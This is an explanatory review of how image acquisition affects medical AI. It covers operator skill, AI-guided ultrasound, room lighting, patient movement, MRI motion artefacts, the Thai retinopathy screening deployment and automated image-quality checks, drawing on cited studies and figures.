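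A paddle then compresses the breast, spreading overlapping tissue apart so that it is less likely to hide a mass or look like one. Compression also makes the breast thinner, which reduces scattered radiation and improves contrast. It holds the breast still too, so weak compression allows the blur that Makino and colleagues found so damaging to the detection of tiny calcium specks.

### Retinal photographs and practice with a camera

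A retinal photographer has to line the camera up with the pupil, hold it at the right distance, focus it, and direct the patient's gaze to get the right part of the retina in the frame. Poor alignment leaves haze or shadow over part of the photograph. Poor focus can hide microaneurysms, the tiny bulges in blood vessels that are often the first sign of diabetic retinopathy.

Duncan, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Standard 7-Field, Clarus, and Optos Ultrawidefield Imaging Systems*, photographed 97 eyes of 50 people with diabetic retinopathy on three cameras. The standard camera needs seven photographs to cover the required area, and the photographer's aim left gaps between them where graders could miss bleeding. Blurring and artefacts at the edges also reduced the usable part of each photograph to about 80%. The two wide-field cameras cover far more of the retina in one shot.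 But in a few eyes, graders missed small new blood vessels that the standard camera had captured, because of problems such as focus and saturation in the wide-field images. New vessels mark advanced disease, which needs more aggressive treatment.

Skill with one camera may not carry over to another. Duncan and colleagues could not grade 3 of the 97 full-retina image sets (3.1%) from the Optos wide-field camera. In their earlier study, which used photographs from 2019 and 2020, nearly 25% of the Optos images were ungradable. They suggest that growing experience with the camera could explain the improvement.

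That is plausible, but the two studies differed in other ways. The earlier one included patients with more advanced disease and used several centres, whose staff had varying experience. In the later one, certified photographers took all the pictures at a single clinic. Duncan and colleagues also excluded people whose eyes were too cloudy for an acceptable wide-field photograph, which would lower the ungradable share however skilled the photographer was. The figures can't show how much of the fall came from practice.

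A comparison of two portable cameras in a Brazilian diabetes screening programme rules out more of the alternative explanations. *Image quality comparison of AirDoc portable retina camera versus eyer* (Brant, Nakayama and colleagues, 2024) tested both cameras on the same 129 eyes of 67 patients, after eye drops had widened the pupils. Retina specialists rejected 21 of the AirDoc photographs (16.3%) and 4 of the Eyer photographs (3.1%). Of the 21 eyes whose AirDoc photograph was rejected, 20 had a readable Eyer photograph, so cataracts or small pupils can't explain much of the gap.

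The remaining explanations are the camera and its operators. The two health professionals in the study were used to portable cameras but knew the Eyer better, and Brant and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity with the AirDoc was one cause of its poorer images. Strict grading may also have contributed. Focus faults affected 20.4% of AirDoc images and 7.2% of Eyer images, while lighting faults affected 40.7% of AirDoc images and 75.2% of Eyer images. The Eyer still had fewer images rejected, so most of its lighting faults must have left the retina readable.

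Separating the two causes would require the photographers to practise with the AirDoc until they knew it as well as the Eyer. A clinic that buys a new camera can make a similar check by comparing the share of each photographer's images rejected in the first weeks with the share rejected a few months later. If the share falls, the staff needed practice. If it stays high for every photographer, the camera or the patients are the more likely cause.

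### Training and written protocols

How much training a novice needs is uncertain, but a few minutes is probably too little. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (Wright, Soh and colleagues, 2026) tabulates earlier trials in which novices scanned hearts with software guidance. In a neurology intensive care unit, 42 operators had a ten-minute lesson and typically made two scans each. About 51% of their parasternal views were interpretable, as were 28% of their images of one apical view. In another trial, one study coordinator trained for two weeks, and 96 of 100 scans were good enough for a program to measure the heart's pumping. The coordinator's learning levelled off after 40 to 60 scans. Critically ill patients are hard to scan, so training may not explain the whole gap between the two trials.

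Wright and colleagues also trained ten people themselves, in two rural towns and four remote communities in Australia. The trainees were six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers, none of whom had scanned a heart before. They had online lessons, a day of in-person practice, and feedback on request. From each person's eleventh scan onwards, the odds of a complete, diagnostic scan were 2.9 times as high as in the first ten.

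The number of scans no longer predicted quality once Wright and colleagues allowed for differences between individual operators, so the apparent learning curve may exist because better operators scanned more. Doctors made 110 of the 181 scans, so the people with the most practice also tended to have the most medical training. A clinic should therefore check each person's images and not assume that a set number of scans makes someone competent. Huh and Park also consider scan counts unreliable and warn that errors can become habits when nobody corrects them.

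Feedback seems to help experienced staff too. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* (Kumari and Meena, 2026) describes an automatic quality-control system in 34 hospitals in Guizhou, China. The share of first-trimester scans that met every standard rose from 39.5% to 82.1% over 36 months. Other improvements during that time may have contributed, and the researchers have not yet linked the better images to better outcomes for mothers or babies.

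A written protocol leaves the operator fewer decisions to make. For an X-ray, it can fix the patient's position, the distance from the tube and the breathing instruction. The *blind sweep*, used in pregnancy ultrasound, goes further. The operator moves the probe along set paths across the abdomen without looking for any particular view, and a model estimates the age of the pregnancy from the video. In early work for *AI system for fetal ultrasound in low-resource settings* (2022), novices in Zambia with eight hours' training made six such sweeps on each woman.

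With blind sweeps, training data can make up for poor technique, because the model can learn from many untidy videos as long as the fetus appears somewhere in them. In a later study of 400 women in Zambia and North Carolina, novices used a handheld device after one day's training, according to UNC (2024), the university that led it. Their estimates of gestational age were off by an average of 3.2 days, compared with 3.0 for expert sonographers. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that the novices' estimates were within a week of the true age for 90.7% of women, compared with 92.5% for the sonographers.

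Newer results are similar, with some conditions. Kumari and Meena describe a 2026 study in which novices scanned 385 women in Chicago and Nairobi. The average error was 4.1 days in Chicago and 4.3 in Nairobi, no worse than the experts' estimates by the study's criterion, but the researchers first had to adapt the model with local data. In Sierra Leone, 81 health workers at seven facilities carried out 2,315 sweep examinations. The method is designed to need little skill, but only 83.8% of the examinations were good enough to analyse, and the workers' skill and whether they had tutorial videos predicted the quality.

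Some evidence that appears to support use by novices comes from expert operators. In *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence*, certified sonographers imitated novices by making undirected sweeps. The study can show how well the model performs on unselected views, but not whether a novice would capture the fetus at that early stage. Two planned studies should provide more direct evidence. Gazzetta, Matenga and colleagues (2026), in *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound*, plan a pilot in Zambia, and *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* describes a test with minimally trained health workers in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa.

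### Software that guides the hand

Other ultrasound software guides the operator during the scan. The lung program tested in *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues, 2025) divides the chest into eight zones and shows where to place the probe for each. A neural network labels landmarks in the live image, such as the lining of the lung and the shadows of the ribs, and the program uses them to calculate a quality score. When the score stays above a threshold, the program records a clip automatically. If this hasn't happened after 60 seconds in a zone, the operator can save the best clip so far.

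Heart ultrasound software gives more specific directions, because the heart's shape on the image shows how the probe is tilted. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) tested a program in which an oval on the screen shows the probe's current position and an arrow shows the target.

In 2020, Caption Guidance became the first such program to get US authorisation. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, eight nurses used it to scan 240 patients. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans adequate for assessing the left ventricle's size and function and any fluid around the heart. The table shows how more recent trials compare.

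| Trial | Who scanned | Patients | Adequate images | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trost and colleagues, heart | 8 nurses new to ultrasound | 240, in two hospitals | 100% for four basic questions; 77.5% for the view of the main lower vein | Experts without AI: 100% and 98.3% |
| Baloescu and colleagues, lung | 21 staff, including 4 doctors with lung ultrasound experience | 176, at four sites | 98.3% | Experts without AI: no significant difference |
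| Wright and colleagues, heart | 10 staff new to heart ultrasound | 181, in six rural and remote communities | 72% for parasternal views; 55% for apical views | None |
| Lenning and colleagues, heart | 14 novices and 10 experienced residents | 3 volunteers | Correct slice: novices 26%, residents 60% | Same people without AI: 17% and 37% |

The nurses in the Trost trial had half a day's training and then practised on up to nine patients. Five cardiologists, who did not know who had made each scan, found all the nurses' scans good enough to judge the size and function of the left ventricle, the size of the right ventricle, and whether there was significant fluid around the heart. But the nurses did worse than the experts on some individual views, including the vein and the apical two-chamber view. For the two-chamber view, 82.5% of the nurses' clips were adequate, compared with 98.3% of the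 experts'.

The trial had no group of nurses scanning without the software, so it can't show how much of the success came from the guidance rather than the training and practice. DESKi, which makes the software, funded the trial and employed several of its authors.

Baloescu and colleagues report that four doctors made 38 of the 176 scans by novices in the lung trial. Nurses, medical assistants, a phlebotomist and a pharmacy technician made the rest after 2.5 hours of supervised practice each. The result doesn't depend on the doctors' experience, because only three scans were inadequate. Even if the other staff made all three, 97.8% of their scans were adequate. It is less clear that they would do as well without the supervised practice.

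Lenning and colleagues had each person scan with and without the AI guidance, in random order. The novices, who had 20 minutes' teaching, took a median of 136 seconds with AI and 75 without. Their images were not significantly better with AI, although the study was small and could have missed a modest improvement. The experienced residents found the correct slice significantly more often with AI. Lenning and colleagues suspect that the novices lacked the hand skills to follow the software's directions.

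The *AI-Augmented Point of Care Ultrasound in Intensive Care Unit Patients* study gave novices two hours of instruction. With AI, they failed to get a usable apical four-chamber view in 6.7% of attempts and a usable parasternal view in 3.3%, while an expert failed in 3.8% for each view. The novices took 142 seconds on average for the apical view, about four times as long as the expert. The novice group included only ten patients, and "usable" meant that a program could measure the heart's pumping, which is a lower standard than a cardiologist's approval of a full scan.

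The Australian results are the most relevant to a small clinic, and they are much weaker than the hospital ones. Only 81 of the 181 patients had a complete scan, meaning adequate images from both chest positions. Caption Health made the software as well as Caption Guidance, so a different developer can't explain the drop from Caption Guidance's earlier results. Wright and colleagues point to training outside a cardiology department, with less mentoring, and to patients from the general community.

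Larger patients were less likely to have a complete scan. No expert scanned the same people, so some may have been hard for anyone to image. The hospital trials suggest that hard-to-image patients can't account for most of the failures, since experts in the Trost trial got adequate clips of every view in at least 98% of patients. But that trial had different patients and excluded people with chest deformities that would limit the views.

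### Deciding when to look further

Guidance software helps an operator capture a particular view, but someone still has to decide whether that view can answer the clinical question. Nearly all these heart and lung trials measured success by whether the images were adequate, not by whether the diagnosis was correct or the patient benefited.

Cardiologists use Doppler ultrasound, which measures blood flow, to find out how badly a heart valve leaks or how narrow it has become, but Wright and colleagues note that current AI systems do not guide operators in using it. A nurse who follows every prompt could therefore collect excellent ordinary heart images from a patient with a murmur and still lack the images that would explain it. Wright and colleagues suggest using guided scans for triage, with full scans for patients who show signs of valve disease or weak pumping. Patients with incomplete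 guided scans would also need a full scan, and in the study 100 of 181 people had incomplete scans.

Lung scans carry a similar risk, because if the operator skips a zone, the scan can miss disease even when every clip is excellent. Huh and Park recommend that programs enforce coverage of every zone, and that hospitals put in writing when a patient needs a CT scan or an expert's review. They also want rules for when staff may override the software's prompts, because people can come to rely too much on the software.

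Staff may not know these limits without being told. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Point-of-Care Echocardiography* cites a hospital survey in which only a fraction of bedside ultrasound users felt confident making and reading the images, and which found gaps in their knowledge of when to use it. According to *Point-of-care ultrasound in obstetrics and gynecology*, an ordinary curved ultrasound probe may be enough to see which way a baby is lying, but early pregnancy needs an internal one. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* notes that children need separate testing because most of the evidence comes from adults.

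The way a clip was recorded can help a clinic identify which clips need checking. In the Trost trial, cardiologists accepted 99.7% of the clips that the software recorded automatically and 93.9% of the best-effort clips, but only 40.5% of those the nurses recorded manually. Manual clips made up 11.3% of the total. A clinic could have a sonographer review every manual clip and repeat the scan when the view is inadequate, which would take far less expert time than repeating every examination.

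## Controlling room light and patient movement

Even with a skilled operator and good equipment, a photograph can come out dark because the room is too bright, or a scan can blur because the patient can't lie still. A clinic can often fix the light with blinds and a light switch. Movement is harder to control because it depends on the patient's age and health, and sometimes on the disease the model is meant to detect.

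### Why a retinal camera needs a dark room

The pupil widens in the dark and narrows in bright light, and a retinal camera has to send its flash in and collect the reflection through it. In most designs, the flash enters as a ring near the pupil's edge and the reflection leaves through the middle. When the pupil is small, the iris, the coloured tissue around it, blocks part of the ring. Less light then reaches the retina and returns to the camera, so the photograph has dark areas. The iris can also reflect some of the flash into the camera lens and leave a pale haze over the picture.

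Small differences in pupil width matter because the amount of light entering the eye depends on the pupil's area. A 3 mm pupil has 56% of the area of a 4 mm one, and it would be too small for any of the six cameras that Srinivasan and colleagues listed.

The camera uses infrared light for aiming, which doesn't narrow the pupil, and the flash ends before the pupil can react, so the first photograph can be good. But the flash then narrows both pupils, and they need time in the dark to widen again. If the nurse doesn't wait, the photograph of the second eye and any retakes come out darker.

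The International Agency for the Prevention of Blindness (IAPB, 2021) specifies that a camera should produce gradable images in a darkened room or, if drops have dilated the pupils, in normal light of 500 lux, about the level of a well-lit office. It should take no more than a minute per image with a reasonably cooperative patient. According to Cleveland Clinic's *AI-powered fundus cameras diagnose diabetic retinopathy*, newer robotic cameras need neither drops nor a dark room. A clinic should check this claim with its own older patients before deciding it doesn't need blinds.

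A dim photograph may still contain faint detail, and a model can learn to use it if the developer trains it on dim photographs. But if almost no light returned to the camera, the photograph contains no detail for the model to learn from.

### The Thai clinics

The best-known account of an AI system used in ordinary rooms comes from Thailand, where the health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes for retinopathy each year. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google had built a deep learning system that detected retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory, and its researchers went to Thailand to see how well it worked when nurses used it.

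Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and made a first assessment. Most could tell something was wrong but not how severe it was. They emailed normal-looking photographs to an eye specialist in batches covering several weeks, and the answers usually took another one or two weeks. Some nurses sent worrying photographs by instant message and typically heard back within days. MIT Technology Review reported waits of up to ten weeks. The AI system could in principle answer in under ten minutes.

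Google had trained the system on high-quality photographs and set it to reject any that fell below a quality threshold. In practice, it rejected 21% of the images. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and *AI in the "Real World"* (Okolo, 2020) lists a lack of suitable screening rooms among the causes of the problem.

Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, and could lose a day's pay. Nurses spent time retaking the photographs or trying to edit them. Slow internet connections added to the delay, because the system sent every image away for processing. One nurse said that a clinic had got through only ten patients in its first two hours, though people had been waiting since six in the morning.

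More training data could have prevented some of this loss, but it is hard to say how much. *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (2024) describes the refused images as acceptable to human readers, which would mean that the images were usable and the system was too strict. Google's own account is more cautious. Beede (2020) writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that blur or dark areas might hide features the system needs, and that clinicians themselves differ on which photographs they can read. To settle the question, a retina specialist would have to review the refused photographs and count the readable ones.

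During the study, the researchers stopped referring every patient whose photograph the system rejected, and had eye specialists first review the photograph alongside the patient's medical records. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip without any change to the model, but it took up specialists' time, which the system was supposed to save.

The fieldwork ran alongside a study of the system's accuracy. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reported on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its result during the visit, and regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the system's sensitivity was 91.4% and the specialists' was 84.8%. Both had a specificity of about 95%.

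So the same system, in the same national programme and at about the same time, read photographs as well as specialists did but frustrated the people using it. Both findings can be true because accuracy figures depend on how a study counts the images its system rejects. The accuracy study also excluded anyone whose eyes the staff could not photograph. The study referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, poor eyesight and ungradable images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review, reports that the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images. That range is too wide for a clinic to base its planning on another clinic's figure.

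In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), a commentary published with the study, Yuan and Lee pointed out that the problems with operators and cameras had no validated solutions. They also noted that faster results help only if patients can then get treatment.

Later results have strengthened the evidence on accuracy. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, published in 2025, the same Google system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease. The Thai system turned patients away too readily, but another Indian study, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, found an AI program whose quality check was too lenient. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and 21 of the 50 had cataracts. The program accepted 99.5% of all the eyes and recognised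 only about 4 of the 50 as unreadable, so it gave results for most of the eyes that the graders couldn't read.

### What dilation and steady light achieve

Eye drops that widen the pupil remove most of the problem. Piyasena, Yip and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, photographed the retinas of 700 people with diabetes at a hospital clinic in Sri Lanka, before and after dilating their pupils. Two trained physicians took the photographs with a hand-held camera and graded them without AI. They called an eye ungradable if less than half of the retina was visible.

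The share of patients with at least one ungradable eye fell from 31.0% before the drops to 11.4% afterwards, and the share with both eyes ungradable fell from 12.0% to 1.1%. (The paper's abstract reports a fall from 43.4% to 12.8%, based on a different way of counting patients.) Because the same people sat for both sets of photographs, differences between patients can't explain the improvement. But the physicians always took the undilated set first, so practice could explain a little of it.

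Dilation also prevented needless referrals. If the clinic had referred everyone with an ungradable photograph, the first physician would have correctly cleared 71.7% of eyes without referable disease before the drops and 94.9% after them. The drops helped by making more eyes gradable. Among eyes that were gradable both before and after dilation, they made no significant difference to accuracy in detecting any retinopathy.

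A clinic in the Canary Islands got a better result still, without using pupil-dilating drops. Guedes Guedes, Saavedra Santana and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, tested a commercial program, EyeArt, on patients from the region's screening programme. They used one camera model and the same lighting throughout, and 1,992 of 1,996 photographs (99.8%) were gradable. Each patient had four photographs, and the four ungradable ones were all from one person with advanced cataracts. The patients were 65 on average, an age at which small pupils are common.

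This shows that undilated photography can work very well in a controlled room, but there was no comparison group to show how much of the success came from the lighting. The researchers also invited participants to a hospital eye department, where staff are likely to have more time and experience than a nurse in a primary care clinic. A busy clinic that copies the camera and the lighting may not reach 99.8%.

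Drops also have drawbacks. They temporarily blur the patient's vision and make driving inadvisable, and Public Health Wales' *Population screening for diabetic retinopathy without mydriasis* cites evidence that this may discourage people from attending. Wales has bought cameras that work without drops and plans to evaluate them. In a small number of people, dilation can also cause angle closure, a sudden and dangerous rise in pressure inside the eye. *A Model for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Communities in Thailand* (2008) had staff watch for it, but still recommended drops because up to 30% of undilated photographs could be unreadable.

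England's screening programme dilates everyone's pupils. Retinal Physician reports that the programme screened 2.2 million people in a year with an uptake of 82.7%, so routine drops are at least compatible with high attendance. Piyasena and colleagues suggest photographing everyone without drops first and dilating only the people whose photographs fail. In their clinic, about seven in ten patients would have gone home without blurred vision. The rest would need a second round of photographs, and the clinic would have to know straight away that the first round had failed.

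### Photographs of skin

Skin photographs need enough light, but the colour of the light matters too. A warm bulb turns skin yellow, and some fluorescent tubes give it a green tint. Phones and cameras try to cancel the tint automatically, but the correction can be wrong when skin of a single colour fills the frame. Dermatologists look for red, brown and blue-grey in a lesion, and networks use colour too, as tests by Burgert and colleagues showed. A colour error is usually an appearance change, and a developer can prepare a model for it by training on photographs taken under many kinds of lamp. A clinic can also put a small card of known colours in the frame so that software can measure and remove the tint.

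A camera sets its exposure for the whole scene, so dark skin against a white sheet often comes out too dark and pale skin against a black background too bright. Where pixels reach the darkest or brightest value the file can hold, detail is permanently lost. Glare from a flash on moist or oily skin also destroys detail in patches. Staff can avoid most of this with soft light from the side, a plain mid-toned background and a second photograph at a different exposure.

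Photos are often out of focus because the camera may focus on a hair, a ruler or the background. Holding the phone too close also blurs the lesion. Stepping back and cropping later usually gives a sharper picture, as long as the lesion still covers enough pixels.

Skin tone complicates lighting, since redness is harder to see on dark skin and the same lamp produces a different picture. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, tested three AI programs on photographs of biopsy-diagnosed lesions. All three did worse than their developers had reported, and worse on dark skin than on light skin. Further training on these photographs closed the gap between light and dark skin, so the photographs of dark skin still contained evidence that the programs had not learned to use. The study didn't vary the lighting,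 so it can't show how much of the original gap came from exposure and how much from having too few patients with dark skin in the training data.

### Patients who cannot keep still

Most of the staff's work with patients is helping people who are old, young, ill or frightened keep still for a few seconds or minutes. Even a simple retinal photograph depends on this. *Taking good retinal images for DR screening* (Tench-Norbal, 2023), a nurse's guide from St Lucia, illustrates the correct position, with the patient's head motionless on the camera's chin rest.

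| Difficulty | Effect on the image | What staff can do | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinking | Eyelid or lashes cover part of the retina | Ask for a blink just before the flash, or retake | Each flash narrows the pupils |
| Trouble looking at a fixed point | Wrong part of the retina in the frame | Move the camera's target light, or use an outside light for the other eye | People with damaged central vision may not see the target |
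| Cataract | Haze over the whole photograph | Dilate, then have a specialist examine the eye | Specialist's time |
| Breathlessness | Blurred diaphragm and lung vessels | Rehearse the breath-hold, scan faster | Faster scans may be noisier |
| Pain | Movement that grows as the scan goes on | Give pain relief first, and start with the most important images | Longer appointment |
| Tremor | Blur and repeated outlines on MRI | Pad the head or limb, time the scan around medication | Padding only reduces the movement |
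| Young child | Sudden, large movements | Practise beforehand, scan a baby asleep after a feed, sedate if necessary | Staff time, risks of the drugs |
| Dementia | Patient forgets the instruction | Repeat it before each scan, let a familiar carer stay | Some examinations remain incomplete |

Neither the photographer nor the patient can do much about cataract, unlike the problems in the other rows. Cataract caused the only failures in the Canary Islands. In Sri Lanka, even a retina specialist with an examination microscope couldn't see into 40 eyes, and 37 of them had advanced clouding of the lens. No training set will help a model read a photograph taken through an opaque lens. But these patients need an eye examination anyway, so referring them is not a waste, unlike referring the Thai patients who had healthy eyes but dim photographs.

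### How movement spoils an MRI scan

A movement during an MRI scan can spoil the whole image, because the scanner doesn't record the picture point by point. In an ordinary photograph, a moving hand blurs but the background stays sharp.

Each measurement records how strongly one pattern of stripes, with a particular spacing and direction, is present across the entire slice. Software adds thousands of these patterns together to make the picture. The scanner takes the measurements one after another, which takes several minutes for a detailed brain scan. If the patient nods halfway through, the head is in a different position for the later measurements than for the earlier ones.

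If the head slides by a distance *d* during the scan, a pattern with *k* stripes per millimetre keeps its strength, but its phase, which records where the stripes fall, changes by 360 × *k* × *d* degrees. After a slide of 1 mm, stripes that are 100 mm apart are out of place by 3.6 degrees, which hardly matters. Stripes that are 2 mm apart are out by 180 degrees, so the bright stripes land where the dark ones should be. The movement therefore degrades fine detail much more than the outline of the head. It causes blur and ghosts, which are faint repeated outlines of the head, because the measurements taken before and after it disagree. If the patient had moved before the scan started, every pattern would have shifted together and the picture would only have been 1 mm to one side.

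Software can correct for a slide of the head during an MRI scan by reversing each phase shift if the movement is known exactly, but most hospitals do not record it. A turn of the head is harder to correct because it changes the direction of the stripe patterns the scanner measures, so the scanner measures some patterns twice and misses others. A model can learn from examples to cope with mild blur and ghosts, but if the scanner missed the fine patterns, a small lesion may not be in the data at all.

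### When movement goes with the disease

Random patient movement adds noise that averages out over many patients, but the effect of movement that is more common in patients with one diagnosis does not average out, as MRI measurements of the brain show.

Reuter, Tisdall and colleagues (2015), in *Head motion during MRI acquisition reduces gray matter volume and thickness estimates*, scanned 12 healthy volunteers several times in one session. The volunteers kept still for two of the scans and moved in set ways during the others. Three widely used programs then measured the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Its grey matter seemed to shrink by roughly 0.7% for every millimetre of movement per minute. Because all the scans took place in one session, this loss was a measurement error, and it always ran in the direction that suggests disease. The error remained after the researchers excluded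 scans that failed a strict quality check. The group was small, but the researchers compared each person's moving scans with their own still scans, which makes the direction of the error convincing.

Suppose that people with early dementia move 2 mm a minute more than healthy volunteers. By that estimate, the dementia group would seem to have 1.4% less grey matter even if the two groups' brains were identical. A study with four times as many people would halve the random error but would not change the 1.4% difference. A model trained on such scans can use blur as a sign of dementia. It would then miss patients at a hospital whose staff are good at keeping people still, and raise false alarms at one where healthy people fidget.

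More scans collected in the same way would strengthen the shortcut, while scans of restless healthy people and of patients who lay still would weaken it. The same error can affect drug trials. Reuter and colleagues warn that a calming drug could seem to protect the brain only because the people taking it moved less.

Disease and image quality are similarly linked in eye photographs. In a study of people attending high-risk diabetes clinics, summarised by ACP (2023), a pupil narrower than 4 mm strongly predicted retinopathy, as did poor kidney function and a longer history of diabetes. Because narrow pupils make photographs dimmer, dim photographs should come more often from people with the disease. A model could learn that dimness predicts retinopathy, and a clinic that discards unreadable photographs would be excluding people at higher risk.

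The link between ungradable photographs and retinopathy looks weaker for the most serious disease. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* reports on a US screening programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives, in which nearly all the risk factors for retinopathy also made ungradable photographs more likely. Among 799 patients with ungradable photographs who had a full eye examination within a year, 2.6% had the advanced form with new blood vessels and 2.9% had swelling of the central retina. These rates were not much higher than in other patients. Milder disease may have been more common, as another 24.0% had a diagnosis of retinopathy with no severity recorded.

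In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, 3,567 people had ungradable photographs at their first screening. They were 72 years old on average. At the next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had retinopathy, and 28.4% still had ungradable photographs. About one in seven of those whose photographs could now be graded had the disease, so an ungradable photograph is a poor reason to leave someone out.

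### Retakes, faster scans and sedation

A retake is the easiest remedy when the cause was brief, such as a blink, a cough or a badly timed breath. Repeating a retinal photograph takes a few minutes, while repeating an X-ray or CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation. An MRI retake may take several minutes on a busy machine, and a patient who moved because of pain is likely to move more the second time. Staff therefore do better to find the cause before repeating the scan. The person who took the image has to notice the fault while the patient is still there.

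Faster scanning gives the patient less time to move. A modern CT scanner covers the chest in a few seconds, which most breathless people can manage. Faster MRI takes fewer measurements, and software has to estimate the rest. The software can get this wrong, as Delfino and colleagues showed when an artificial lesion vanished from a brain scan at eight times the normal speed. For a restless patient, a moderately faster scan with slightly less detail is often still better than a full-length one with heavy ghosting. But if the model's developer trained it on full-length scans, the fast scan is an acquisition shift, and the clinic should test the model on fast scans.

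Sedation is the last resort for young children and for adults who can't cooperate. It requires fasting, trained staff to watch the patient's breathing, and a recovery period, so a short scan can take half a day. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that long or repeated use of general anaesthetics and sedatives in children under three may affect the developing brain. In people with dementia, sedatives can worsen confusion and raise the risk of a fall. Preparation is safer where it works, and some children don't need sedation if they have a calm room and ten minutes of practice in a mock scanner.

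Sedation also changes which patients lie still. If a hospital sedates mainly its sickest children, their scans will be sharper than those of healthy children, the reverse of the pattern in the dementia example. A clinic that records sedation, retakes and visible movement with each scan can later check whether the model's scores reflect illness or how still the patient lay.

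## Grading image quality and counting the rejected images

Even a clinic with trained operators, dark rooms and staff who are patient will produce some poor images. It has to decide which of them the model may analyze and what happens to the people whose images are rejected. The choice of which images to reject also affects the accuracy figures, because many studies calculate sensitivity and specificity only on the images that passed.

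The clinic first defines how good an image must be for its task. It then chooses a way to measure quality, checks the measurements against the judgments of skilled readers, and sets a rule for handling images that fail.

### Defining "good enough"

An image can be good enough to find one disease but too poor to find another. In *How does image quality affect radiologists' perceived ability*, researchers degraded 45 mammography cases, and radiologists felt that blur and noise hampered them more with calcifications than with soft tissue lesions. This fits the accuracy that Makino and colleagues measured. Software processing after the exposure also mattered, so the clinic should grade the file that the model will receive, not an earlier version.

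Researchers define a gradable retinal photograph differently. Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images*, called a photograph gradable if less than half of it was obscured or badly exposed, less than half was blurred, and the whole optic disc was in the frame. The optic nerve leaves the eye at the disc, and new blood vessels there threaten sight. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* required at least 80% of the retina to be visible, with the vessels clear as far as their third branching. A photograph with the disc and 60% of the retina in clear view would be gradable by Nderitu and colleagues' definition but ungradable by the 80% rule. Clinics therefore need to check each other's definitions before comparing their shares of ungradable photographs.

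### Measuring quality

Trained people can grade images, but this is slow and expensive. Software can instead measure physical properties such as noise, sharpness and contrast, and compare them with limits. A developer can also train a neural network to grade images, using examples that people have already graded.

Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) combined several such tools in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. They used 21,862 chest X-rays, one per patient, from 39 centres in seven countries, and kept three of their five datasets for testing. Their quality score passed 96.7% of the good images but caught only 34.0% of the poor ones. The poor images it missed were mostly those with scratches or dead pixels, which were especially common in one of the test collections. With those images excluded, the score caught all the other poor ones, including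 blurred, low-contrast and over-sharpened images. A clinic should therefore ask which faults a quality tool can detect, and check its own images for them.

The pipeline also removes written markers from X-rays, since a model can use them as a shortcut. Selby and colleagues trained networks to recognise front-on chest views. The network trained on the original images did significantly worse when they erased the text, while networks trained without text did well either way. File headers were a poor way to identify the view. The field meant to describe it did so for only 56.5% of X-rays, and in 2.9% of those it would have labelled a side view as front-on.

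In *Automatic detection of simulated artifacts on T1w magnetic resonance images*, Mutsaerts and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of quality check for brain MRI. They added blur, ghosting, motion or noise to 1,000 good scans at ten levels of severity, producing 40,000 degraded scans. The first check applied fixed rules to 62 measurements of each scan, the second applied classical machine learning to the same measurements, and the third applied deep learning networks directly to the images.

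Each check was scored with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a useless check scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The networks scored between 0.83 and 0.97. The other two checks scored at least 0.75 on severe faults, but no more than 0.15 on subtle ghosting and noise. A check with an index of 0.15 that passes 90% of good scans catches only a quarter of the faulty ones.

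Subtle faults are worth catching, because Reuter and colleagues found that movement made the brain look smaller even on scans that had passed a strict quality check. But all the faults in the 2026 comparison were simulated, so the networks may have learned to recognize traces left by the simulation software. A hospital would need to test the networks on its own faulty scans.

The evidence so far is against using a general AI model that accepts pictures to judge image quality. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) reports that some models gave mammograms higher quality scores after researchers added random specks. In *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (2025), a model adapted to medicine described a severely degraded CT scan as "good quality and suitable for diagnosis". The researchers suspect that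 medical training taught it to recognise anatomy but not image faults.

### Checking agreement between graders

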